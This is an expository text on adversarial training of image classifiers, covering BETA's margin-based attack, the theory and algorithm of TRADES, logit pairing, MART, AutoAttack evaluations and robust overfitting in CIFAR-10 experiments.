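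Even for linear classifiers, a falling loss doesn't determine which classifier training produces. When a boundary can separate the classes with a margin, many classifiers can drive the loss towards zero, and some keep the boundary further from the images than others. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues studied which of these classifiers gradient descent finds. They considered deep networks too difficult to analyse directly with the techniques of the time. *The best algorithm for adversarial training* argues that the distance to the boundary has to be large in the attacker's own measure, such as the largest change to any pixel, and that ordinary gradient descent is implicitly biased towards a large distance in a different measure.

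### Is cross-entropy the right loss for the attacker?

So far the worst case has meant the largest cross-entropy. But the aim is to prevent mistakes, and Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the perturbation with the largest cross-entropy may not cause a mistake. Ordinary training can safely minimize cross-entropy in place of the error because cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it far enough also lowers the error. An attack maximizes cross-entropy instead, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error rises.

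Cevher illustrates this with four classes, the first of which is correct. One attacked image gets the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) and another gets (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25). The model misclassifies only the first image, but the second has a higher cross-entropy loss (1.35 compared with 0.71), so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy will pick the image that the model still classifies correctly.

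Even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss a change that causes a misclassification. Robey and colleagues construct a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, and limit the change to a straight-line distance of 0.8. The change with the largest cross-entropy lowers the correct class's score from 1 to 0.2, but the other two scores stay at 0, so the prediction is still correct. A different change of the same length lowers the correct class's score only to 0.43 but raises a wrong class's score to 0.57, which makes the prediction wrong.

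One objection is that training on the images an attack finds guarantees no improvement in robustness. That goes too far, because the minimax guarantee still holds that a network has no adversarial examples in a ball where its largest loss is below 0.69. The objection is reasonable when the loss is higher. With ten classes, an image can be correctly classified with a loss of almost 2.30 or misclassified with a loss just above 0.69, so between those values a correctly classified image can have a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one. With two classes, the range and the problem disappear. PGD still fools CIFAR-10 networks on about half of the test images, so many images probably fall in this range.

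### Separate goals for attacker and defender

The proposed remedy is to give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises the margin

zⱼ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)

which is the score of class j minus the score of the correct class, and then keeps the change with the largest margin over all wrong classes. If that margin is positive, the image is an adversarial example. If the largest possible margin is negative, the ball contains none. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, now on the image the attacker has chosen. In game theory this is a non-zero-sum game, because one side's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss.

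The algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), takes repeated gradient steps towards each wrong class, projects each result back into the ball, and returns the most successful one. This requires nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. BETA removes the mismatch between the losses, but its searches are still approximate and can miss the maximum.

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested it against five attacks. The table shows the lowest robust accuracy across the five. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on separate validation images, and "last" is the checkpoint at the end of training.

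| Training | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA is 0.7 percentage points more robust than PGD training and 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. These gains are small, and the results don't include the variation between repeated runs. The 20-step version gains another point of robustness but needs 180 attack gradients per image, compared with 10 for PGD. BETA's clearest advantage is at the end of training, by which point the PGD-trained network has lost about four points to robust overfitting. Saving the best checkpoint avoids most of that loss without BETA.

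The choice of loss also affects testing. At its best checkpoint, the PGD-trained network scored 45.9% under 40 steps of PGD with cross-entropy but 43.6% under ten steps of BETA, so the usual attack overstated its robustness by 2.3 points. On nine of the strongest published CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack in about a fifth of the time. Testers could already avoid this overestimate before BETA, because a targeted attack in AutoAttack did equally well with 30 steps.

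Separate objectives for the attack and for training can also make proofs easier. Robey and colleagues cite work on two-class problems in which the attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy. If m is the margin in favour of the correct class, ordinary cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and the reflected version is −log(1 + eᵐ). Both grow as m shrinks, so the same image maximises both. But when the model is confident and correct, ordinary cross-entropy is almost flat in m, while the reflected loss still has a slope of nearly −1, so PGD can make progress. The cited work uses this to prove that both the attack and training converge, but only for two-layer networks and linearly separable classes.

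## What does TRADES optimise, and why was it proposed?

PGD training uses one loss for two different faults. A network can misclassify the clean image, or it can classify the clean image correctly and change its answer under attack. TRADES, short for "tradeoff-inspired adversarial defense via surrogate-loss minimization", has a separate term for each:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

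Here p(x) is the network's class probabilities for the clean image, and p(x + δ) is its class probabilities for the altered one. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is the largest change in the prediction that an allowed perturbation can cause, and β sets its weight.

Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES because little theory connected PGD training's loss to the error rate that people care about, and because PGD training has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Their theory is less complete than the paper's title, "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy", suggests. TRADES does add the missing setting, a coefficient called β. When they raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% and accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%.

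### Earlier penalties on changed predictions

In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) had already added almost the same penalty as TRADES to ordinary training, with a limit on the straight-line distance between the two images. They wanted to reduce overfitting, not to stop attackers. Since the KL divergence needs no label, their method could also learn from unlabelled images.

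For logistic regression, the penalty is approximately

½ · σ(1 − σ) · ε² · ‖w‖₂²

where σ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. The factor σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.018 when its score is 4 or −4. The penalty on the weights therefore fades as the model grows confident, as in FGSM training. But in FGSM training it fades only when the model is confident and right. Here it fades just as much when the model is confident and wrong, because the label plays no part.

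A year later, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, penalised changes in the network's output under random Gaussian noise. They wanted to make networks robust to everyday distortions such as JPEG compression, thumbnails and cropping. They computed the ordinary loss on the clean image only and used the noisy copy only in the penalty, as TRADES later did with its perturbed copy. Training on noisy copies as extra examples had made the network underfit. On an image-ranking task, its score fell from 7,312 to 5,065 at the stronger of two noise levels.

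Stability training uses random noise, which rarely comes near the worst image in the ball, so it offers no protection against an attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way and measured 94.6% accuracy on clean images and 0.15% under 20 steps of PGD.

### The ImageNet claims for logit pairing

The closest forerunner of TRADES is adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan and colleagues proposed in 2018. It trains on clean and PGD images with their labels, and also penalises the distance between the model's scores, or logits, for a clean image and its PGD version. They reasoned that ordinary adversarial training gives both images the same label, but gives the model no information that an altered image is closer to its own original than to another image of the same class.

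On ImageNet the penalty seemed to work very well. It raised accuracy under the strongest white-box attack to 27.9%, from 3.9% with training on the mixture alone. None of the attacks took more than 10 steps.

Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released model with the same budget of 16. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 reduced its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98.6% of the images. Plots of the loss showed why short attacks had failed. Around some images, the loss surface was bumpier and lower than in an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps to climb it.

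Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The released one was also not the version they mainly recommended. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, point out that its label loss used only clean images. They therefore trained several versions themselves. These are their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 16, twice the usual one:

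| Images in the label loss | Logit pairing | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | No | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| PGD only | Yes | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |
| Clean and PGD | No | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Clean and PGD | Yes | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Clean only | Yes | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |

The default attack overstated every model's robustness by a factor of two or more. Under the strong attack, pairing still added about three points, but only when the label loss included clean images. Mosbach and colleagues could not rule out that this gain came from a distorted loss surface, and they tested on only 1,000 images. The last row is the most relevant here because TRADES also combines a label loss on clean images with a penalty for change.

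Engstrom and colleagues also objected that logit pairing's training objective departs from the minimax problem in two ways. First, it adds a loss on clean images, while the minimax formula measures the loss only on worst-case images. Second, its training attack aims at a chosen wrong class instead of looking for the highest loss. The first objection also applies to TRADES, but the second does not, because the TRADES attack maximises the same quantity that appears in its penalty.

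The distance between scores is also a poor measure of how much a prediction changes. Suppose a two-class network gives scores of (10, 0) to a clean image and (6, 0) to the altered one. The distance is 4, but the probability of the first class only falls from 0.99995 to 0.998. If the scores go from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the distance is only 2, but the prediction flips. The KL divergence is 0.002 in the first case and 0.46 in the second, so it is larger when the prediction changes more.

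### Clean error plus boundary error

The theory behind TRADES starts from an identity. An image counts towards the robust error if the network misclassifies anything in the ball around it, including the image itself. Either the network already misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the clean image correctly and some other image in the ball gets a different answer. In the second case the decision boundary runs through the ball. Nothing falls into both groups, so

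robust error = clean error + boundary error

where the boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across.

The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images had a clean error of 12.7%. Its boundary error was at least 41.5%, the gap between its clean accuracy and its accuracy under PGD. With ordinary training, the same network had a clean error of 4.8% and a boundary error of at least 91.7%. PGD training therefore more than halved the boundary error but raised the clean error by about eight points.

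Zhang and colleagues built a small example in which lowering one of the two errors raises the other. Each input is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The interval is divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive. If ε is 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
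|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first is the Bayes classifier, which gives the more likely label at every point and so has the lowest possible clean error. But every point is within ε of the edge of its stripe, so the attacker can always reach the next stripe. The second classifier has no decision boundary, so the attacker cannot change its prediction.

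If the boundary error has weight w, the total is w for the first classifier and 1/2 for the second, so the first is better when w is below 1/2. The user makes this choice by setting β. The example is artificial in one respect, since moving an input from 0.05 to 0.12 also changes its true label, which the usual budgets for photographs are meant to prevent. It can't show whether real images force such a choice.

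### Calibrated losses and the upper bound

Training needs a surrogate loss for both errors. For two classes with labels 1 and −1, let f(x) be the network's score and φ a surrogate loss that depends on the margin y·f(x). Suppose that an input has label 1 with probability η. The expected loss at that input is

η · φ(f) + (1 − η) · φ(−f)

The loss is classification-calibrated if, for each η other than one half, every score that is zero or has the wrong sign gives an expected loss that exceeds the minimum by at least some fixed amount. Without this property, minimising the loss could lead to predicting the less likely label.

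With the base-2 logistic loss, log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for a margin m, and η = 0.8, the best score is 1.39 and its expected loss is 0.72. The best score on the wrong side is 0, with an expected loss of 1. A wrong-side score therefore raises the expected loss by at least 0.28. It also raises the chance of a mistake by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. The function ψ maps this increase in the chance of a mistake to the smallest possible increase in expected loss, so ψ(0.6) = 0.28. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe showed in 2006 that a classifier's clean error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most ψ⁻¹ of its excess loss, the amount by which its average loss exceeds the minimum.

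Zhang and colleagues, who include Jordan, added the boundary error. Their Theorem 3.1 holds for every classifier, every distribution of data and every λ above zero:

robust error − lowest possible clean error ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess clean loss) + E[ max over x′ of φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ ) ]

In the proof, the 2006 result covers the clean error. For the boundary error, the product f(x) · f(x′) is negative when the two predictions differ. The theorem requires the loss φ to be at least 1 at zero, which holds for all the usual losses with suitable scaling. So φ is at least 1 for every image whose prediction the attacker can change, and its average is at least the share of such images.

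The boundary error counts only correctly classified images, but the bound in this proof drops that condition and counts every image near the boundary. The penalty in TRADES therefore also applies to images that the network gets wrong.

### In what sense the bound is tight

Theorem 3.2 shows that, for any gap between 0 and 1, one can construct a distribution, a classifier and a λ that make the two sides of the bound arbitrarily close. Therefore, no smaller bound built from the same two quantities can hold for all data.

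However, the construction uses two points where "positive" is at least as likely as "negative", and a classifier that predicts "negative" everywhere. This classifier has no boundary, so its boundary error is zero. A small enough λ makes the penalty vanish too, which leaves only the 2006 bound on clean error. The theorem therefore doesn't show how closely the penalty follows the boundary error when the classifier has a boundary.

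Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap on an easy problem, telling MNIST 1s from 3s at a budget of 0.1. The two sides differed by about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, which they took as evidence of tightness. But the robust error was itself only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it was supposed to track. (Both figures relied on a 20-step attack, so the exact values could be higher.)

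The training objective differs from the theorem's bound because Zhang and colleagues dropped ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and relied on λ to compensate. Dropping it has no effect with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), because ψ(θ) = θ. With the logistic loss, however, an excess loss of 0.01 still allows an excess error of 0.12, so near the optimum the bound puts far more weight on the clean loss than the objective does.

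The simplified sum is still an upper bound on the robust error, because each φ is at least 1 whenever the corresponding mistake occurs. A suitably scaled PGD training loss is also an upper bound, though Zhang and colleagues argue that it may be loose on complex problems. Neither theorem compares the two bounds, so the case for TRADES over PGD training depends on experiments.

The theorems do not apply to more than two classes. For that case, Zhang and colleagues proposed an extension that they call a heuristic. They replaced φ with a multi-class loss, such as cross-entropy, and moved λ outside the loss, where 1/λ became the weight β.

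### Does a low loss guarantee a low robust error?

Calibration, as defined in 2006, concerns clean error. Researchers later studied which losses have the corresponding property for robust error and found that the usual ones do not have it.

For example, suppose an image is equally likely to have either of two labels. A network that gives the same answer throughout the ball has a robust error of one half, which is the lowest possible. If a network's score is instead 0.01 in one part of the ball and −0.01 in the rest, the attacker can find a wrong answer for either label, so the robust error is 1. But the largest logistic loss in the ball, now using the natural logarithm, is 0.698, close to the lowest possible expected loss of 0.693. As the two scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches this minimum while the robust error stays at 1.

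TRADES with a KL penalty has the same weakness. The clean loss in this example is almost exactly 0.693, and the divergence between the two nearly even predictions is about 0.00005. Multiplying the divergence by 6, or even 60, doesn't change the conclusion.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama proved in 2020 that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error when the classifiers are linear. Frank and Niles-Weed later found the exact condition for unrestricted two-class classifiers when the attacker maximises the loss itself. When both labels are equally likely for an input, some nonzero score must have a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Convex losses can't satisfy this, because the average of φ(f) and φ(−f) is never below φ(0). A ramp loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin goes from 0 to 1, and is flat elsewhere, does satisfy it. However, its gradient is zero for badly misclassified images,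 and the error rate is avoided as a training loss for the same reason. These results also have to cover every distribution, while most photographs don't have two equally likely labels.

### The algorithm

For each batch of images, TRADES does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel.
2. Run K steps of PGD from there, using the gradient of the divergence between the clean and the current prediction.
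3. Compute the cross-entropy on the clean images and β times the divergence on the final pair of predictions, and update the weights once on their sum.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of 0.007 and a budget of 0.031. Apart from the form of the attack steps, almost everything differs from PGD training:

| | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the clean image | None | Cross-entropy with the true label |
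| Loss on the attacked image | Cross-entropy with the true label | β times the divergence from the clean prediction |
| What the attack maximises | Cross-entropy with the true label | Divergence from the clean prediction |
| Where the attack starts | A random point in the ball | Next to the clean image |

The starting noise is only about a quarter of one brightness level, but the attack would fail without it. If p is the clean prediction and q the current one, the derivative of KL(p ‖ q) with respect to the score of class i is qᵢ − pᵢ. At the clean image q equals p, so the divergence is at its minimum and every derivative is zero. The sign of the gradient is then also zero, and no pixel moves. With the noise, the gradient is very small but nonzero, and taking its sign produces a full step.

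Miyato and colleagues had met the same difficulty in 2015. Close to the clean image, the divergence is approximately ½ · rᵀHr for a small change r, where the matrix H describes how sharply the divergence curves in each direction. They started from a random direction, computed the gradient a short distance along it and rescaled that gradient to the full budget. The gradient is roughly H times the starting direction, so it leans towards the directions in which the divergence rises fastest. One round was enough in their experiments. The first step of the TRADES attack is similar but takes the sign of the gradient instead of rescaling it, and the remaining steps continue from the resulting point.

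Miyato and colleagues, however, held the clean prediction fixed when they differentiated the penalty, so the gradient passed only through the prediction for the altered image. They reported better results with this method. TRADES differentiates through both predictions, so training can reduce the penalty by bringing the prediction for the altered image closer to the clean one or by making the clean prediction less confident.

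### Cross-entropy in the paper, KL in the code

In their 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues define the penalty as a general loss between two predictions and say they used cross-entropy in the experiments. They also give cross-entropy as the example in the instructions for their code. But the code computes the KL divergence, and later researchers have mostly done the same. The attack library Torchattacks includes the inner search of TRADES as a separate attack, with KL and the same 0.001 noise.

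The two are closely related:

cross-entropy(p, q) = KL(p ‖ q) + entropy(p)

The entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how undecided the clean prediction is. The attacker can't change it, so the search for the worst image is the same either way. (Zheng and colleagues had mixed up the names in the opposite direction. The formula that they call a KL divergence is a cross-entropy.)

The choice between KL divergence and cross-entropy affects how the weights are trained. Cross-entropy penalises an uncertain prediction even when no attack can change it, and this penalty can be larger than the one for an image whose prediction does change. If an attack moves the prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the KL divergence is 0.226 and the cross-entropy is 0.551. If the prediction stays at (0.6, 0.4) throughout the ball, the KL divergence is zero and the cross-entropy is 0.673.

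KL behaves more naturally but loses the link to the theory. When a two-class prediction flips, the cross-entropy between the two predictions is always at least log 2, so dividing it by log 2 gives an upper bound on the boundary error, as the theorem requires. KL has no such minimum, since a change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) flips the prediction with a divergence of 0.0008.

### Two images under both losses

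Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 or 6 in their main experiments. The following comparison uses β = 6, the KL version and two classes. The second column gives the probability of the true class on the clean image, then on the attacked one.

| Image | Probability of the true class | PGD training loss | Clean loss | KL | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.226 | 1.46 |
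| B | 0.3 to 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.20 | 0.028 | 1.37 |

The network classifies image A correctly before and after the attack, and misclassifies image B both times. Under PGD training, B's loss is more than three times A's. Under TRADES, A's loss is slightly higher than B's, and 93% of A's loss comes from the penalty. Because the penalty applies even when the attack fails, TRADES widens the distance between correctly classified images and the decision boundary.

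The penalty on B is only 0.17 because the attack hardly changes the prediction, and the penalty doesn't depend on whether that prediction is right. TRADES has no term that compares the prediction on the attacked image with the true label. It can only correct the prediction on the clean image and rely on the penalty to bring the attacked prediction closer to it.

At this β, the penalty can prevent the correction. Suppose an update raised the probability of the true class on the clean image B from 0.3 to 0.6 and left it at 0.2 on the attacked image. The model would now classify the clean image correctly, and the PGD training loss would stay at 1.61. But the TRADES loss would rise from 1.37 to 2.80, because the two predictions would be further apart. With β = 1, the same update would lower the TRADES loss from 1.23 to 0.89.

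The attack can also make a misclassified image easier to classify, because it looks for the largest change from the model's current prediction, in any direction. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.3, moving it to 0.5 produces a divergence of 0.082, while moving it to 0.2 produces one of 0.028. When both are within reach, the attack therefore raises the probability. The penalty then pulls this better prediction back towards the original wrong one.

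### MART and the misclassified images

Under the strict definition, an adversarial example exists only if the network classified the original image correctly, but PGD training and TRADES treat all images alike. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) started from this mismatch in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*.

To test whether the distinction matters, they trained a small CIFAR-10 network on PGD images at a budget of 8/255 until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They took the 13% it got wrong and an equally large group it got right, then retrained the network several times, each time changing the training for only one group. Leaving the misclassified images unaltered sharply reduced robust test accuracy, while doing the same to the other group had only a slight effect. Replacing PGD with FGSM, a weaker attack, on the misclassified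 images made almost no difference, so the network needs to train on altered versions of these images, but they don't have to be the worst ones. Adding a KL penalty to the loss on the misclassified images clearly improved robustness, and by more than adding it for the correctly classified group.

Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), minimises

BCE(p(x′), y) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p(y | x))

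BCE(p(x′), y) = −log p(y | x′) − log(1 − largest probability of a wrong class at x′)

BCE (boosted cross-entropy) is the PGD training loss plus a term that widens the margin over the strongest wrong class. The factor 1 − p(y | x) makes the penalty large on images the network gets wrong and small on those it gets right. The weight λ plays the role of β in TRADES. The attack maximises cross-entropy with the true label, as in PGD training. Wang and colleagues also tried maximising the KL divergence but saw no benefit.

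With λ = 6, the MART loss is 1.16 for image A and 3.34 for image B. The label loss on the attacked image, which TRADES had removed, accounts for 3.22 of image B's loss, so MART mainly restores that term.

Researchers disagree about the KL term on such images. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) calls aligning the predictions for misclassified examples unnecessary or even harmful, whereas MART applies the penalty most strongly to those examples. The retraining experiment partly reconciles the two, because it added the KL term to a loss that already pulled the attacked image towards its true label. In TRADES, the KL term is the only one that involves the attacked image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) derives a different upper bound on the robust error and applies more regularisation to images that are easier to attack.

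On a wide CIFAR-10 network, MART's robust accuracy at the best checkpoint was between two and three points higher than that of TRADES, under both 20-step PGD and a margin-based attack. Some of this gain comes from MART's boosted cross-entropy rather than its attention to misclassified images. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy instead and kept the rest of the method, robust accuracy fell substantially.

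## Does TRADES beat PGD training when both are tested equally?

In 2019, TRADES led PGD training by almost ten percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of that lead came from differences in training length and settings. When these are matched, TRADES leads by about one point and scores two or three points lower on clean accuracy. On some harder datasets, it has no lead in robust accuracy.

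### The results of 2019

Zhang and colleagues trained the same wide residual network that Mądry and colleagues had used in 2017. They attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.031:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Mixture of clean and adversarial images | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

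With β = 1, TRADES beats PGD training on both clean and robust accuracy. With β = 6, its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower than PGD training's, but its robust accuracy is 9.6 points higher. The mixture also includes a loss on clean images but did slightly worse than PGD training, so adding that loss does not by itself explain TRADES's gain.

Lengthening the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the accuracy of the β = 6 model only to 56.43%. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) points out that the TRADES test code starts PGD from a random point, which differs from the description in the TRADES paper, so it repeated its own tests with a random start for a fair comparison.

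Two other results from 2019 are less impressive. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of PGD, TRADES scored 96.07% and PGD training 96.01%. On CIFAR-10, under transfer attacks made with an ordinary network, TRADES scored 87.6% and PGD training 84.4%. This 3.2-point lead may only reflect better classification of clean images, because the TRADES model in this test (β = 1) was also 3.2 points more accurate on clean images than the PGD-trained model.

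To measure the effect of β, Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with ten different values. Here are six of them:

| β | Clean | PGD, 20 steps, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β grows, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy, falling from about 4.2 points for β between 0.1 and 1 to less than half a point for β between 3 and 5. On MNIST, raising β over the same range lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

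TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, against about 2,000 submissions. Contestants defended classifiers for Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. Attackers could see only a model's predicted label, not its gradients or its confidence. A defence's score was the average straight-line distance by which an attacker had to change an image before the model misclassified it. The TRADES entry scored 11.41% higher than the runner-up.

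The win shows that TRADES works outside the setting of its own paper, against attacks that other people designed. It is weak evidence about which of the two losses is better, because the teams entered different networks and trained them differently. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the runner-up also used multi-step adversarial training, with a rule for stopping the attack early.

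### AutoAttack on the released models

A 20-step PGD attack could have favoured one of the two methods. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is less likely to do so because its attacks fail in different ways and use the same settings for every model.

The first two attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and checks its progress after 22 of its 100 steps and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. Each step also carries over part of the previous movement, which smooths the path.

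One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a ratio of scores, which it maximises separately for each of nine wrong classes t:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. If the true class scores 5 and the next three classes score 3, 2 and 1, the ratio for the strongest wrong class is −2/3.5, or about −0.57. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so overconfidence alone doesn't weaken this attack, though it can weaken one that uses cross-entropy.

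The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and succeeds if that change is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. An image counts as robust only if none of the four attacks succeeds.

These are the results for three released CIFAR-10 models. The third comes from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), which used PGD training but stopped it early.

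| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.9% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| PGD training, 2020 | 85.3% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 61.4% | 53.4% |

(The budget was 0.031 for TRADES and 8/255, which is very slightly larger, for the other two.)

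Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of both TRADES and the 2017 model is about three points below the published figures, so TRADES keeps its lead over that model. But the 2020 model, which has the same type of loss as the 2017 one, is slightly ahead of TRADES in both clean and robust accuracy.

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under the same test, AutoAttack, but the models differ in size and training. For example, RobustBench lists the 2020 model as twice as wide as the other two, which probably accounts for some of its robustness. A fair comparison of the losses also requires equal training.

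### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that prolonged adversarial training can make a model less robust. In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can, because test accuracy tends to keep improving or at least hold steady. Rice and colleagues repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment, which runs for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and reduces the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under ten steps of PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept improving.

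They called this robust overfitting, and it occurred on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, with 100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The attack used in training still works here, unlike in the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training. The network becomes very robust on its training images but generalises worse and worse to new ones.

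This made the 2019 comparison unfair. The PGD-trained network had trained for all 200 epochs. The TRADES paper reports 100 epochs for its own method, but Pang and colleagues found that the code stops after epoch 76, one epoch after it lowers the learning rate, which is close to when robustness peaks. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for the full schedule of the 2017 experiment, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%, a drop similar to the one they saw with PGD training.

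They then took the best checkpoint from PGD training and tested it with the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper. It scored 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Their own implementation of the attack was a little stronger and gave 56.8% for PGD training and 55.0% for TRADES. (They say that the two networks had the same architecture, but they give its depth as 28 layers, while Zhang and colleagues give 34.)

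Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint using the test images, which can inflate its measured accuracy. They checked for this on a smaller network by using 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop. The resulting model had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set, so selecting on the test images made little difference.

Other ways of reducing overfitting worked less well than early stopping. On the smaller network, robust accuracy at the end of training was 51.2% with a patch of each training image blanked out and 50.9% with pairs of images blended. Wider networks were more robust but still lost accuracy late in training. Only combining early stopping with a large set of additional unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping alone. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of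 nearly all recent improvements on PGD training, including TRADES.

### How much the training settings matter

Pang and colleagues found this conclusion puzzling, because TRADES had also stopped early. Rice and colleagues' PGD-trained network was more robust than the one from 2017 even without early stopping, so something else had to differ.

A comparison of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 found almost no agreement in their settings. Training ran for 30 to 300 epochs, with 32 to 256 images per batch. Weight decay, here a penalty on the squared weights, ranged in strength from 0.0001 to 0.0005. Most papers did not treat these choices as important.

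TRADES and the PGD training of Rice and colleagues differed in three such settings:

| Setting | TRADES | PGD training, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Start of the training attack | Small Gaussian noise | Random point in the ball |
| Batch normalisation during the attack | Stored averages | Statistics of the current batch |

Pang and colleagues report that switching between the two sets of choices can change robust accuracy by about five points, several times the difference between the methods in the 2020 comparison. The difference in choices put TRADES at a disadvantage in that comparison.

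Weight decay matters most, and a slightly different value can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. With weaker weight decay, the network learns faster but also begins to overfit sooner. Earlier overfitting explains only part of the difference, because a weight decay of 0.0005 remained better even when Pang and colleagues reduced the learning rate before overfitting could start.

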